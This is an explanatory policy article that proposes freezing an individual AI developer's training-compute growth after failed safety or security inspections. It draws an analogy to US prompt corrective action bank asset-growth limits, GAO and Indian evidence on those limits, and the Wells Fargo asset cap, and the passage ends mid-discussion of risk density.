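# Caps on an AI developer's training compute growth, modelled on asset-growth limits for weak banks

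## What is a cap on training compute growth?

A cap on training compute growth is a proposed restriction that a regulator would place on a single artificial intelligence (AI) company if it found the company's safety or security measures inadequate. The company could not train models with more computing power than it had used before until it fixed the problem. For example, suppose an inspection in March shows that a thief could copy a developer's most capable model from its servers. The regulator works out how much computation the developer used for training from January through March, and orders it to use no more than that in any later quarter until its security passes a second inspection. Meanwhile, the developer can keep training models within that limit, doing research and selling access to its models.

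A US banking rule called prompt corrective action, in force since 1992, generally bars a bank from growing its total assets while its capital is below any of the required minimums. Capital is the part of a bank's funding that belongs to its owners and absorbs losses first, so the rule keeps a bank with little protection against losses from taking on more risk.

The equivalent for AI is a growth cap, a limit on how fast one developer's compute may rise from a fixed base. A growth cap of zero, as in the example, is a freeze. A capped developer is "weak" only in that a regulator has found it short of a safety or security standard. It may well be the largest and richest company in the field.

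### Training compute and its stages

The AI models discussed here are very large sets of numbers, called parameters. Training exposes a model to data and adjusts its parameters a little at a time to improve its output. Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic this takes. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as an addition or a multiplication.

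A FLOP count is easy to confuse with a chip's speed, which engineers measure in FLOP per second. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, illustrate the difference with Nvidia's A100, which is rated at 312 trillion operations per second. One A100 running at that speed for a week performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP.

Developers train large language models in stages. In pretraining, the model processes trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) and learns to predict the next one. Fine-tuning continues training on a much smaller set of chosen examples, such as good answers to users' questions. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as math or programming problems, a grader scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores.

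For pretraining, there is a standard approximation:

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six has a simple origin. Passing one token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how each parameter should change takes about four more. A model with 10^12 (one trillion) parameters and 5 × 10^13 (50 trillion) training tokens therefore needs

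6 × 10^12 × 5 × 10^13 = 3 × 10^26 FLOP.

That is about 16 weeks of work for 100,000 A100s at their full rated speed, which chips do not sustain in practice. The formula includes only active parameters, the ones used to process a given token, because many current models send each token through only part of the network. For comparison, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks computing trends, lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Grok 4 dates from 2025, and newer runs are probably larger.

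The formula undercounts reinforcement learning, because the model must generate attempts for a grader to score, and each generated token takes roughly another two operations per parameter. This hardly mattered in 2024, when Heim and Koessler reported that fine-tuning usually added around 1% to pretraining compute (one small robotics model was an exception) and advised regulators to count pretraining alone. That advice is now dated, since developers put far more compute into reinforcement learning to produce models that reason at length. Lawmakers have counted more than pretraining. Recital 111 of the EU's AI Act includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. The *FRONTIER Act*, a bill Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House in July 2026, counts the original training run plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other substantial modification.

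### Why regulators look at compute

Regulators ultimately care about harm, and compute is several steps removed from it. Heim and Koessler, following a few earlier papers that suggested compute thresholds, set out the case for using compute anyway. More training compute lowers a model's loss, a measure of its prediction errors, along fairly regular curves called scaling laws. Lower loss tends to go with better performance on practical tasks. More capable models can do more damage when people misuse them or when the models pursue goals their developers did not intend, and more people come to rely on them. These links are imperfect, and Heim and Koessler accept that compute is only a "very crude proxy" for risk.

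A cap on compute is attractive because compute can be measured early and easily. A developer can estimate the compute of a training run before starting it, from the planned size of the model and the amount of data. Companies already make this estimate for their own budgets. Heim and Koessler estimated that a 10^26 FLOP run would cost about $70 million at optimistic 2024 chip rental prices. By contrast, developers can't test what a model can do until there is a model to test. Outsiders can also check compute. A cloud company knows how many chips a customer used and for how long, without seeing the customer's training data or model design.

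Evasion is also difficult, at least in the short run, because with a given training method, a developer that uses less compute gets a worse model. But methods improve, and analysts use the term "effective compute" for physical compute adjusted for those improvements. LawAI, a legal research institute, warned in comments on a draft California report that thresholds based on training compute may become obsolete as efficiency improves. It said the same could happen through distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, and inference scaling, in which a finished model uses more computation on each question. LawAI still preferred compute thresholds, combined with other metrics, to thresholds based on the developer's characteristics.

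Even so, compute may not be a good thing to cap. Heim and Koessler want regulators to use it as an initial filter to pick out models for closer scrutiny, and they argue that it should generally not decide which protective measures a developer must take. On their reasoning, a crude metric should trigger only light duties, and a growth cap is a heavy one. This objection has less force against a growth cap because a finding of inadequate safeguards determines who faces the restriction, and compute is only the quantity that the regulator freezes. The objection still partly applies, because if compute tracks risk only loosely, freezing it gives the regulator only limited control over risk.

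A cap also needs more exact measurement than a threshold. When Heim and Koessler wrote, there was no standard method for measuring training compute. They did not think the details were critical, because the compute used in large runs was growing about fourfold a year. At that pace, a 20% error in the count changes when a developer crosses a threshold by less than two months. Under a freeze, an error of that size can determine whether a developer is found to comply.

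### How fast training compute grows

The effect of a freeze depends on how much training compute would otherwise have grown. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated on November 5, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown five times per year since 2020 (90% confidence interval: four to six times), doubling every 5.2 months. Across a wider range of AI models, it finds growth of 4.4 times per year since 2010, mostly from higher spending.

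Fivefold growth per year is about 50% per quarter. A six-month freeze would leave a developer on that trend with a little under half the training compute it would otherwise have had, and a one-year freeze would leave it with a fifth. These figures are only a guide, because the trend describes individual training runs at the frontier, while a cap might count everything a developer trains in a quarter. Large runs also start and stop, so a developer's quarterly total could jump or fall for reasons unrelated to its long-term growth.

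Epoch AI attributes the trend to developers using more chips in parallel, training for longer, and using better chips. It expects the scale-up to continue through 2030, but estimates that the combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing by only 2.5 times per year. If both growth rates hold, frontier runs can keep up their pace only by lasting longer or by using a rising share of the world's chips. If their growth slows instead, a freeze of a given length would set a developer back less.

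### How a cap differs from a threshold, a ceiling and a halt

People use "compute limit" for several different measures. The table applies four of them to a developer that used 3 × 10^26 FLOP for training last quarter, all on one model. The 10^27 FLOP ceiling is an invented figure.

| Measure | Who is bound | What this developer may do next quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP | Every developer above it | Train with any amount, subject to duties such as reporting and testing |
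| Absolute ceiling of 10^27 FLOP per model | Every developer | Train a model more than three times as large in compute |
| Growth cap at zero (a freeze) | This developer alone | Train with up to 3 × 10^26 FLOP in total |
| Order to stop training | This developer, or the whole industry | Train nothing that the order covers |

The familiar way to regulate training compute is to set a threshold that triggers duties. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The provider must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. In the United States, Executive Order 14110 required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Under either rule, a developer that performed the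 duties could use as much compute as it could afford.

The best-known call for a ceiling is a 2023 open letter, which a U.S. Senate bill of March 2026, the *AI Data Center Moratorium*, quotes in its findings. The letter called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. This ceiling was a named model rather than a number of FLOP, but the effect would have been similar. No developer could have gone above it, however good its safeguards, while a developer with poor security could have grown as fast as it liked below it. A growth cap restricts the developer with poor security, at whatever scale it has reached, and leaves its competitors alone. Most other proposals to pace AI address the industry as a whole.

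An order to stop training is the harshest of the four, and a regulator would presumably want strong evidence before issuing one. A freeze burdens the developer less, so a regulator could justify it earlier and on a less alarming finding, but it doesn't address dangers that already exist. In the example of the insecure servers, the thief can still copy the model. The freeze only prevents the developer from using more compute to train a model more worth stealing before it has secured the servers.

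### Whether any law or bill contains one

As of early December 2026, no known law, and no known bill in the US Congress, contained a growth cap on an individual developer. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a law firm's survey from November, covers bills on frontier safety, data centers, cybersecurity and workers, and describes no such cap. It is less certain whether any bill in a US state legislature or another country contains one.

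Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act comes closest to a growth cap. It would allow the Secretary of Commerce to suspend or restrict one developer's development, deployment or internal use of a named model. The order must state the criteria for lifting it and describe any corrective action that would end the danger, and the Secretary must rescind it once the developer meets the criteria. A growth cap has much the same structure, but the Act's trigger is an "imminent catastrophic risk", defined as a present or impending risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, through one of a few listed routes such as help with a biological weapon. Weak security alone would not usually meet that test. The bank rule applies earlier, when a bank's capital has fallen below a required minimum but the bank may still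 be far from collapse.

Section 8 orders also apply to particular models, whereas a growth cap would limit a developer's total compute. An order would extend to modified versions of the named model and to the developer's later models trained in substantial part on its outputs. It would not, by default, prevent the developer from starting a larger run for an unrelated model. The Secretary may restrict any part of a model's development, so an order could perhaps include a compute limit, but only for the models it covered. The time limits would also be awkward for a growth cap, which would last until the repair. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional order lapses after 45 days and a final order after 90, and renewal requires a new finding of imminent catastrophic risk.

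Other bills are less like a growth cap. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) lists throttling "compute allocation" among several graduated responses that the Department of Homeland Security should consider, but it concerns AI systems already in operation. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposed by Senator Sanders and Representative Casar, would pause advanced AI development for everyone until a new federal regulator has rules in place. A department would then issue permits for advanced development and define what counts as advanced through a "rolling threshold", as reported in The News International's *Democrats propose AI training permits with up to 20 years in prison* (2026). A regulator with that power could conceivably write a growth limit into a weak developer's permit, though the bill's sponsors have not advertised this use.

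None of these texts is settled. The Sanders–Casar bill was still in committee in November, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (2026). Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, relay a Politico report that Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act and may proceed without Obernolte, her Republican co-author. The reported changes concern incident reporting, state laws and AI systems that help build their successors. Bills that have not passed when the current Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

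## How do limits on asset growth at weak banks work, and have they reduced losses?

The US limit on asset growth at weak banks is part of prompt corrective action (PCA), a package of restrictions that Congress passed in 1991. Researchers have tested the package as a whole rather than the growth limit on its own. In the United States, they found little sign that PCA reduced losses from bank failures. Results from India, which has a similar system, are more favorable, but India's current rules do not automatically cap a weak bank's assets.

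After the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, critics faulted regulators for moving too late and too gently against failing lenders. Congress responded with section 1831o of title 12 of the U.S. Code, which requires regulators to step in at set points. Its stated purpose is to resolve banks' problems at the least possible long-term loss to the Deposit Insurance Fund, which repays depositors when a bank fails.

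### The five capital categories

Regulators measure a bank's capital in two ways. The leverage ratio divides capital by average total assets and treats a government bond and a risky loan alike. Risk-based ratios give risky assets more weight. The three risk-based ratios count different types of capital because some types absorb losses better than others. Common equity tier 1 is mostly ordinary shares and retained profits, tier 1 adds some preferred shares, and total capital adds items such as debt that a failed bank repays only after its other debts.

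The statute lets regulators set most of the numbers. The table shows the ratios in the *Formal and Informal Enforcement Actions Manual* (2022) of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which runs the deposit insurance fund.

| Category | Total capital | Tier 1 | Common equity tier 1 | Leverage ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalized (meets all) | 10% or more | 8% or more | 6.5% or more | 5% or more |
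| Adequately capitalized (meets all) | 8% or more | 6% or more | 4.5% or more | 4% or more |
| Undercapitalized (misses any one) | below 8% | below 6% | below 4.5% | below 4% |
| Significantly undercapitalized (misses any one) | below 6% | below 4% | below 3% | below 3% |
| Critically undercapitalized | Tangible equity of 2% of total assets or less | | | |

Some of the largest banks must also meet a supplementary leverage ratio, and small banks with plenty of capital can choose a simpler test.

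### From the first notice to closure

The restrictions start when a bank has notice that it is undercapitalized. The regulator can give notice by letter, but the FDIC also treats a bank as notified once it files a Call Report (a quarterly financial statement) or receives a final examination report that puts it in one of the three lowest capital categories.

The bank must then stop paying dividends, and it needs approval to buy another company, open a branch or enter a new line of business. It generally has 45 days to submit a capital restoration plan, and the regulator generally has 60 days to decide on it. The regulator may accept the plan only if it uses realistic assumptions, is likely to succeed and would not appreciably increase the bank's risk. Any company that controls the bank must also guarantee that the bank will follow the plan, though the law limits the company's liability to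 5% of the bank's assets.

The growth limit applies from the same moment. The bank averages its total assets at the close of each business day in the quarter, and that average may not exceed the previous quarter's. Regulators can let some banks with less than $300 million in assets use weekly figures. Daily averaging makes the limit hard to dodge, because a bank gains little by selling assets on the last day of the quarter and buying them back the next morning. A bank that shrinks this quarter has a lower limit next quarter.

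The U.S. Code allows an exception if three conditions hold:

- the regulator has accepted the bank's capital restoration plan;
- the increase in assets is consistent with that plan; and
- the bank's ratio of tangible equity to assets rises during the quarter, fast enough for it to become adequately capitalized within a reasonable time.

The statute joins the conditions for growth with "and", so a bank with an approved plan still may not grow in a quarter when its equity ratio is flat or falling. The statute takes precedence over the FDIC's manual, which condenses the conditions and joins them with "or", making an approved plan look sufficient.

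When a bank becomes significantly undercapitalized, or when an undercapitalized bank fails to submit an acceptable plan or carry it out, regulators must take at least one step from a list of harsher measures. They can order the bank to sell new shares, merge, drop a risky activity, replace its directors or reduce its total assets, or they can set a stricter growth limit. Ordering the bank to shrink is optional, but the law presumes that regulators will require new capital or a merger, restrict dealings with affiliates and limit the interest the bank pays on deposits, unless they find that a given step would not help.

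The last stage is closure. Subsection (h) of the U.S. Code's *Prompt corrective action* section gives the regulator 90 days after a bank becomes critically undercapitalized to appoint a receiver or conservator, or to document why another action would work better.

Subsection (g) adds a route that doesn't depend on capital. If a regulator finds a bank in an unsafe or unsound condition, after notice and an opportunity for a hearing, it can treat an adequately capitalized bank as though it were undercapitalized. It could therefore impose the growth limit on a bank that meets every ratio, but nothing obliges it to. (The Federal Reserve's 2018 asset cap on Wells Fargo came from a separate enforcement order.)

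### Why the law limits growth

A bank with $100 of assets and $3.50 of equity owes $96.50 to depositors and other creditors. Its leverage ratio is 3.5%, below the 4% minimum. If it borrows $10 and lends it out, it has $110 of assets and the same $3.50 of equity, and the ratio falls to 3.2%.

Growth of this kind makes failure more likely and more expensive. Before the bank grew, a 3.5% fall in the value of its assets would have wiped out its equity. Afterwards, a 3.2% fall would be enough. If the assets lost 10% of their value, creditors and the insurance fund would be short $6.50 before the growth and $7.50 after it.

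The bank could get back to 4% by raising $0.50 of equity and using the cash to repay debt, which would leave $4 of equity and $100 of assets. Or it could sell $12.50 of assets and repay debt with the proceeds, which would leave $3.50 of equity and $87.50 of assets. The sale would restore the ratio to 4% only if the bank sold the assets for their book value. If it got $12.25 for them, its equity would fall to $3.25 and the ratio would reach only 3.7%.

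To illustrate the exception, suppose the regulator has accepted a plan and the bank grows to $102 in a quarter while its equity rises to $3.70. Its ratio goes from 3.5% to 3.6%. At that pace it would reach 4% in about a year, and the regulator would have to judge whether that is a reasonable time.

Deposit insurance is the other reason to limit growth. The FDIC generally insures deposits up to $250,000 per depositor. Without insurance, customers of a weak bank would withdraw their money or demand more interest, and the bank would struggle to expand. Insured customers have little reason to do either, so a nearly insolvent bank can still attract deposits and lend them out.

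Its owners may want it to take large risks with that money. Suppose the bank's equity has fallen to $1, and it takes in $20 of new insured deposits to make loans that have an even chance of gaining $4 or losing $6. On average the loans lose $1. If they pay off, the owners have $5. If they fail, the bank ends up $5 short, the insurance fund covers the gap, and the owners lose only their $1. The loans therefore raise the average value of the owners' stake from $1 to $2.50. Owners with $10 of equity would turn down the same loans, because they would bear the whole loss.

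A weak bank may take big risks in the hope of recovering, which economists call gambling for resurrection. The growth limit stops it from gambling with new deposits, and regulators' power to limit the interest rates it pays makes it harder for the bank to attract them. But the bank can still gamble with the assets it has, since it can sell government bonds and make risky loans without changing its total assets. The risk-based capital ratios reflect some of that added risk, and regulators can order a bank to stop an activity they consider too risky.

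The studies of PCA described below don't measure how often weak US banks gamble by growing. There is better evidence for a related habit, which doesn't require a bank to grow. Bhamidipati, Kashyap and colleagues, in *Regulatory Credit Supply Shocks, Reallocation, and Real Economic Outcomes*, cite earlier research showing that undercapitalized banks keep lending to failing borrowers to avoid admitting that old loans have gone bad.

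### Losses in the financial crisis

US bank failures fell from 180 in 1992 to 4 in 2004, but the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, attributes the decline to good economic conditions. The financial crisis was PCA's first serious test. More than 300 banks failed between 2007 and early 2011, at an estimated cost to the insurance fund of almost $60 billion.

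GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) followed the 569 banks that fell into one of the three lowest categories between January 2006 and September 2010. Of these, 270 failed, and every failure cost the fund money. At the end of the period, another 223 were still undercapitalized or on the FDIC's list of problem banks, and only 30 were open and free of both problems. The other 46 had dissolved, many through mergers, at little or no cost to the fund.

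GAO then compared the 270 failures with 25 banks that failed without entering PCA. The median loss to the fund was 27.7% of assets for the PCA banks and 29.1% for the others, but the average loss was higher for the PCA banks, at 28.0% compared with 25.6%. Once GAO adjusted for the banks' financial condition before they failed, the PCA banks' losses were 1 to 3 percentage points lower, but the difference was not statistically significant.

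This is a weak test, and it doesn't prove that PCA has no effect. The comparison group has only 25 banks, and GAO thought they differed from the rest. They tended to be larger, and they may have had more capital but less stable funding. The comparison also covers only failed banks, so it leaves out any that PCA might have saved. FDIC officials told GAO that banks often hold extra capital to stay clear of the thresholds, and that the 90-day deadline gives buyers time to inspect a failing bank, which raises their bids. Both effects could reduce losses without showing up in the figures.

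Even so, PCA did not prevent large losses. Regulators told GAO that it was not designed for such a sharp downturn, in which banks could deteriorate faster than the rules assumed. Nearly half of the banks that failed had been undercapitalized for two quarters or less, so the growth limit had at most about six months to affect them. By the time it applied, they had already made most of the loans that caused them to fail. In addition, 40% of the failed PCA banks skipped the first stage because they were already significantly or critically undercapitalized when they entered.

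### Capital falls late

A bank's capital falls when the bank records a loss, which can be long after a borrower gets into difficulty. GAO tested whether other measures would have given earlier warning. Its statistical model combined indicators that researchers had identified in the 1990s, such as overdue loans, earnings and reliance on unstable funding, with a measure of how concentrated a bank's lending was. Overdue loans were especially informative. An increase of one standard deviation in overdue loans raised a typical bank's chance of failing within a year from 2.8% to 7.8%.

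The model also identified banks that PCA had missed. Its estimates for early 2008 put the average risk of failing within the next year at about 20% for banks that later failed without entering PCA, compared with about 3% for healthy banks.

Regulators often knew that a bank was in trouble before it failed. Of 252 failed banks that GAO checked, 82.5% had been on a regulator's watch list within two years of failing, and the median time from listing to failure was 631 days. Regulators had time to act but often did not. Among 60 banks that failed between January 2008 and June 2009, half had faced no enforcement action outside prompt corrective action (PCA) until their last 180 days.

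GAO recommended that regulators consider additional triggers tied to unsafe practices, and 23 of the 29 experts it surveyed wanted some change to prompt corrective action. An earlier trigger would also restrict some banks that were never going to fail. Regulators raised the capital ratios in 2013, but as of June 2015 they had added no trigger based on anything other than capital, according to GAO's follow-up.

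Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank failed in March 2023 after growing rapidly. GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2024) found that Silicon Valley Bank's assets grew by 198% from 2019 to 2021 and Signature's by 134%, compared with a median of 33% for 19 similar banks. GAO counts such rapid growth as a sign of risk in itself. The growth limit did not restrain either bank's growth, because it applies only after a bank's capital has fallen below a minimum. The two failures may cost the insurance fund an estimated $22.5 billion.

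Deposit insurance explains less here than in the gambling example, because both banks relied heavily on deposits above the insured limit, whose owners had good reason to withdraw them at the first sign of trouble. Supervisors had seen problems at the banks as early as 2018 but did not escalate their response in time. They could have used subsection (g) if they had judged either bank unsafe, but that power is discretionary. GAO wants a trigger that would require them to act.

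GAO asked Congress to consider requiring non-capital triggers, but as of February 2026, Congress had not acted. In August 2026, Federal Reserve staff told GAO they were still evaluating their procedures for escalating concerns into enforcement actions. An AI developer has no capital ratio, so a cap on its compute would need some other trigger.

### Evidence from India

India's central bank, the Reserve Bank of India, introduced its own version of prompt corrective action (PCA) in 2002 and revised it in 2017. The revised rules set thresholds for capital, bad loans and profitability, and sort banks into three tiers of severity. Breaching a single threshold is enough to place a bank under PCA.

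Bhamidipati and colleagues studied how lending changed at twelve banks that entered this regime at different dates between October 2015 and May 2018. They compared the change in each bank's lending after it entered with the change over the same period at lenders that had not entered. They counted only the two stricter tiers as intervention, because the mildest tier hardly affected operations. Their data covered secured corporate loans from 2013 to 2019, and they classed a firm as high-risk if its profits were less than twice its interest payments.

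Lending by the affected banks fell by about 8.5 billion rupees per bank per quarter. Most of the drop was in loans to high-risk firms, which fell by about 6.2 billion rupees. The amount lent to low-risk firms showed no statistically significant change, although the banks made fewer loans to them. Lending by the two groups of lenders had followed similar trends before the intervention, which makes it more likely that PCA caused the difference.

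High-risk firms that had borrowed from these banks were mostly unable to replace the money. They also borrowed less from other banks, and their borrowing from non-bank lenders did not increase significantly. Their sales fell by about 18% and their spending on salaries by about 12%. In industries with many affected borrowers, credit shifted toward low-risk firms, which the researchers interpret as healthier firms expanding once banks stopped supporting weaker competitors. Their estimates support a more modest claim, that low-risk firms in those industries did better than high-risk ones and slightly increased their fixed assets, but apparently not their sales. The evidence for higher productivity across whole industries is mixed.

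When the researchers compared the affected banks only with banks in the mildest tier, which were also weak, the difference in overall lending was no longer significant, but lending to high-risk firms still fell more at the affected banks. PCA therefore seems to have changed who got loans, but part of the overall decline may have happened because the banks were weak. Banks in the mildest tier also cut risky lending. The researchers suggest that they did so to avoid the stricter tiers, which is plausible, though those banks' own weakness could explain some of it.

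The results conflict on whether the banks became safer, which is what matters to the insurance fund or whoever else pays for a failure. The affected banks' risk-weighted assets fell by more than a third relative to other banks, and their profits rose on some measures. But their capital ratios fell by about 0.9 percentage points, and bad loans rose as a share of lending. The researchers regard this as a clean-up in which banks finally recognized old losses. If so, balance sheets would become safer later, but the study doesn't show that they did.

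In countries where courts are slow, some companies that could repay a loan stop doing so when their bank looks weak, because they no longer expect it to lend to them again. A second Indian study, *Preventing Strategic Defaults In Response to Deteriorating Bank Health* (Kashyap, Mahapatro and Tantri, 2022), tested whether PCA discouraged this. It compared loans from banks just past a PCA threshold with loans from banks just short of one. Banks so close to the threshold should be similar in other respects, so a sudden difference in repayment is probably due to PCA.

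Late payment fell at the threshold by 1.1 times its average rate before the intervention. A drop that large is possible only if the rate at these banks started above average, so the direction of the result is more reliable than its size. The published version, *Preventing Defaults in Response to Deteriorating Bank Health* (Kashyap, Mahapatro and Tantri, 2026), keeps the main finding and adds that an earlier reform, which made banks set aside money for bad loans sooner, strengthened the effect.

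The improvement appeared only where the central bank stepped in soon after a mild breach, not where a bank had fallen far past the thresholds before entering PCA. This fits GAO's complaint about late triggers and is perhaps the most useful finding for anyone designing a similar rule. The effect on repayment may not carry over to the United States, because it was concentrated in parts of India with inefficient courts.

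### The growth limit on its own

None of these studies isolates the effect of the growth limit. In the United States, an undercapitalized bank faces the dividend ban, the recovery plan, closer monitoring and the growth limit together. Comparing it with a bank outside PCA measures the combined effect of these measures, and GAO's comparison found no clear effect.

The Indian results are even weaker evidence about the effect of a cap on assets. Before 2017, India's rules restricted the growth of risk-weighted assets at banks with too little capital, but the central bank left several banks out of prompt corrective action (PCA) despite large breaches. The 2017 rules no longer made that restriction mandatory. They require limits on dividends, new branches and managers' pay, along with fresh capital from owners and larger provisions for bad loans. The central bank can still order a particular bank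 to curb its lending. The fall in risky lending could have come from such orders, closer supervision or the banks' own caution, and the studies can't separate these causes.

The case for the growth limit itself therefore rests mainly on the leverage arithmetic and the argument about gambling. The arithmetic holds because a bank that obeys the limit can't lower its ratio of capital to assets by expanding. The savings depend on how many weak banks would otherwise have grown, and in a crisis many may already be shrinking. Researchers could learn more from cases where regulators used subsection (g) to impose the growth limit alone on a bank with adequate capital, if there have been enough to study.

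## What did seven years under an asset cap do to Wells Fargo?

The cap kept Wells Fargo at roughly the same size for seven years while every other large US bank grew, and it probably cost the bank billions of dollars in profit. The bank eventually repaired its risk management, but it is hard to tell how much the cap contributed. The cap also seems to have pushed deposits into smaller banks, which may have made those banks more fragile.

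The Wells Fargo case is a closer precedent for AI than prompt corrective action because the bank had enough capital and the regulator faulted its controls instead. A regulator that capped an AI developer over weak security would also be judging the quality of a company's controls. Between 2002 and 2016, Wells Fargo employees opened millions of unauthorized or fraudulent accounts to meet sales targets (Muccigrosso, *What's next for Wells Fargo as asset cap penalty ends*, 2025). The Federal Reserve, the US central bank and a supervisor of large banks, blamed a strategy that put growth ahead of managing risk (*Responding to widespread consumer abuses and compliance breakdowns by Wells Fargo*, 2018). The bank had no effective firm-wide system for managing risk, so news of serious violations did not properly reach its board.

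### The terms of the order

On February 2, 2018, the Federal Reserve barred Wells Fargo from growing beyond its total consolidated assets as of December 31, 2017, which American Banker's *Wells Fargo's asset cap is turning 5. How will it end?* puts at $1.95 trillion. The limit covered the parent company and its subsidiaries together, so the bank could not make room by moving loans from one subsidiary to another. According to Auto Finance News, the bank could exceed the limit only with the regulator's prior approval.

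The Federal Reserve judged compliance by the bank's average daily assets over two quarters, which left some room for temporary swings. If assets averaged $1.93 trillion in one quarter, they could average $1.97 trillion in the next. The cap also stayed fixed at the bank's 2017 size, so Wells Fargo could shrink and later grow back to it. Under the statutory limit for undercapitalized banks, a bank that shrinks gets a lower limit the next quarter.

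The order let the bank keep taking deposits and making loans. But Janet Yellen, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called the restriction "unique and more stringent" than earlier penalties for similar practices, according to Business Standard's *Yellen's blow to Wells Fargo*.

To get the cap lifted, the bank had to complete several steps, which the law firm Paul, Weiss described in a memo to clients:

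1. Write two plans, one to improve the board's oversight and one to improve the management of compliance and operational risk. Wells Fargo (2018) said it would submit them within 60 days.
2. Get the plans approved by the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, then adopt them and carry them out.
3. Have outside experts, whom the Reserve Bank had to find acceptable, review the improvements by September 30, 2018.
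4. Satisfy both the Reserve Bank and the Federal Reserve's director of supervision with that review.

The rest of the order would remain in force until the improvements had become part of the bank's normal operations and had passed a second outside review. Wells Fargo also agreed to replace four directors by the end of 2018, although the order did not require it.

### Why a cap planned for months lasted seven years

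On this timetable, the cap could have ended in late 2018, and the bank expected it to do little damage. Its chief executive, Tim Sloan, said changes to the balance sheet could cut 2018 profits by up to $400 million, less than 2% of the previous year's $22.2 billion profit, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fed caps growth at Wells Fargo over sham accounts, other consumer abuses* (2018). A year later, the bank expected the cap to last through 2019, according to *Fed shackles weigh on Wells Fargo* from Risk.net, a financial news site.

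The Federal Reserve lifted the asset cap on June 3, 2025, more than six and a half years after the deadline for the first review. By then, the Federal Reserve (2025) had examined the outside reviews and assessed the bank's governance and risk management itself. According to Capital Brief, the decision still came two quarters earlier than expected. The rest of the order ended on March 5, 2026, when the Federal Reserve (2026) said the repair work had "spanned nearly a decade".

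The cap could last seven years because the order set a deadline for the bank's review but no expiry date for the cap, which would stay in place until Wells Fargo satisfied its supervisors. A final order under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, would lapse after 90 days unless renewed.

The Federal Reserve loosened the cap once before lifting it. On April 8, 2020, it temporarily eased the limit so that Wells Fargo could lend more to small businesses hit by the coronavirus pandemic, according to Risk.net's *How the Fed's asset cap changed Wells Fargo*. The bank had not yet met the conditions for lifting the cap, but the Fed made the exception because the public needed the loans. The exception was narrow, and S&P Global Ratings' *Bulletin* (2020) warned the same day that the size of the balance sheet remained a challenge for the bank.

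### Growth and profit

Wells Fargo's assets barely changed from the end of 2017 to the first quarter of 2025, while those of its large US competitors grew by between 18.5% and 141.8%, according to Risk.net's *Wells Fargo's seven-year freeze sees rivals surge ahead*. Capital Brief reported that JPMorgan Chase added nearly $2 trillion and Bank of America about $1 trillion. If Wells Fargo had matched its slowest-growing large competitor, it would have reached about $2.3 trillion. Instead, it fell from third to fourth among US banks by assets.

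The cap may not explain the whole gap. The scandal could have cost the bank customers even without a cap, and the bank's assets were not always close to the limit. They fell by $56 billion in 2018, leaving the bank about 3% below its 2017 size. The cap could still have had an effect at that size, because a bank can't fully control how much its customers deposit and needs some room to avoid a breach. But Charlie Scharf, a later chief executive, said in the cap's sixth year that it was "not a material limitation" at that moment, given trends in deposits and the demand for loans. Bloomberg's *Wells Fargo CEO Says Fed Asset Cap Will Cause Pain, Eventually* quotes him adding that it had been one before and would be again. By May 2024, he was telling investors that the bank could do more corporate lending and trading without the cap, PYMNTS's *Wells Fargo CEO* reports.

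How much profit the cap cost Wells Fargo is also uncertain. InvestmentNews' *Wells Fargo asset cap has hit bank hard* (2020) reports a Bloomberg calculation that the bank had lost about $4 billion in profit by August 2020. That is about $1.6 billion a year, or 7% of the bank's 2017 profit, and several times what Sloan had forecast for 2018. The estimate relies on a guess at what the bank would have earned without the cap, and it leaves out the cap's last five years or so.

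### What the bank gave up

A bank at its asset limit has a reason to turn away deposits, because the cash it receives counts toward its assets. In the first quarter of 2018, Wells Fargo pushed out $15 billion of deposits from financial institutions in response to the cap, according to Risk.net's *Wells Fargo cuts deposits to meet Fed order*. By 2020 it had also reduced its spare cash and expanded its reverse repo business, in which a bank lends cash for a short time and holds securities as collateral.

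Under Scharf, the bank sold its asset management business, corporate trust division, student loans, rail equipment leasing unit and most of its commercial mortgage servicing, according to The Daily Upside's *Unshackled Wells Fargo Fights to Regain Momentum Lost in Penalty Box*. The cap was probably not the reason for all of these sales. Selling student loans frees room under an asset cap, but selling an asset manager frees much less, since most of the money it manages belongs to clients and isn't on the bank's balance sheet.

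The bank also expanded in businesses that added little to its assets. Its investment banking fees rose by 62% in 2024, while the cap was still in force. A bank can earn a fee for advising on a merger without adding a loan to its books. Christopher Marinac, an analyst at the investment bank Janney Montgomery Scott, told Muccigrosso that the cap had forced Wells Fargo "to be creative in how it made money".

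### Did the bank take more risk within the cap?

Like the statutory limit, the cap let Wells Fargo replace safe assets with risky ones. Risk density, which is risk-weighted assets divided by total assets, helps show whether it did. A bank with $60 of loans that count in full and $40 of cash that counts as zero has a risk density of 60%. If it lends out $10 of the cash, its total assets stay at $100 but its risk density rises to 70%.

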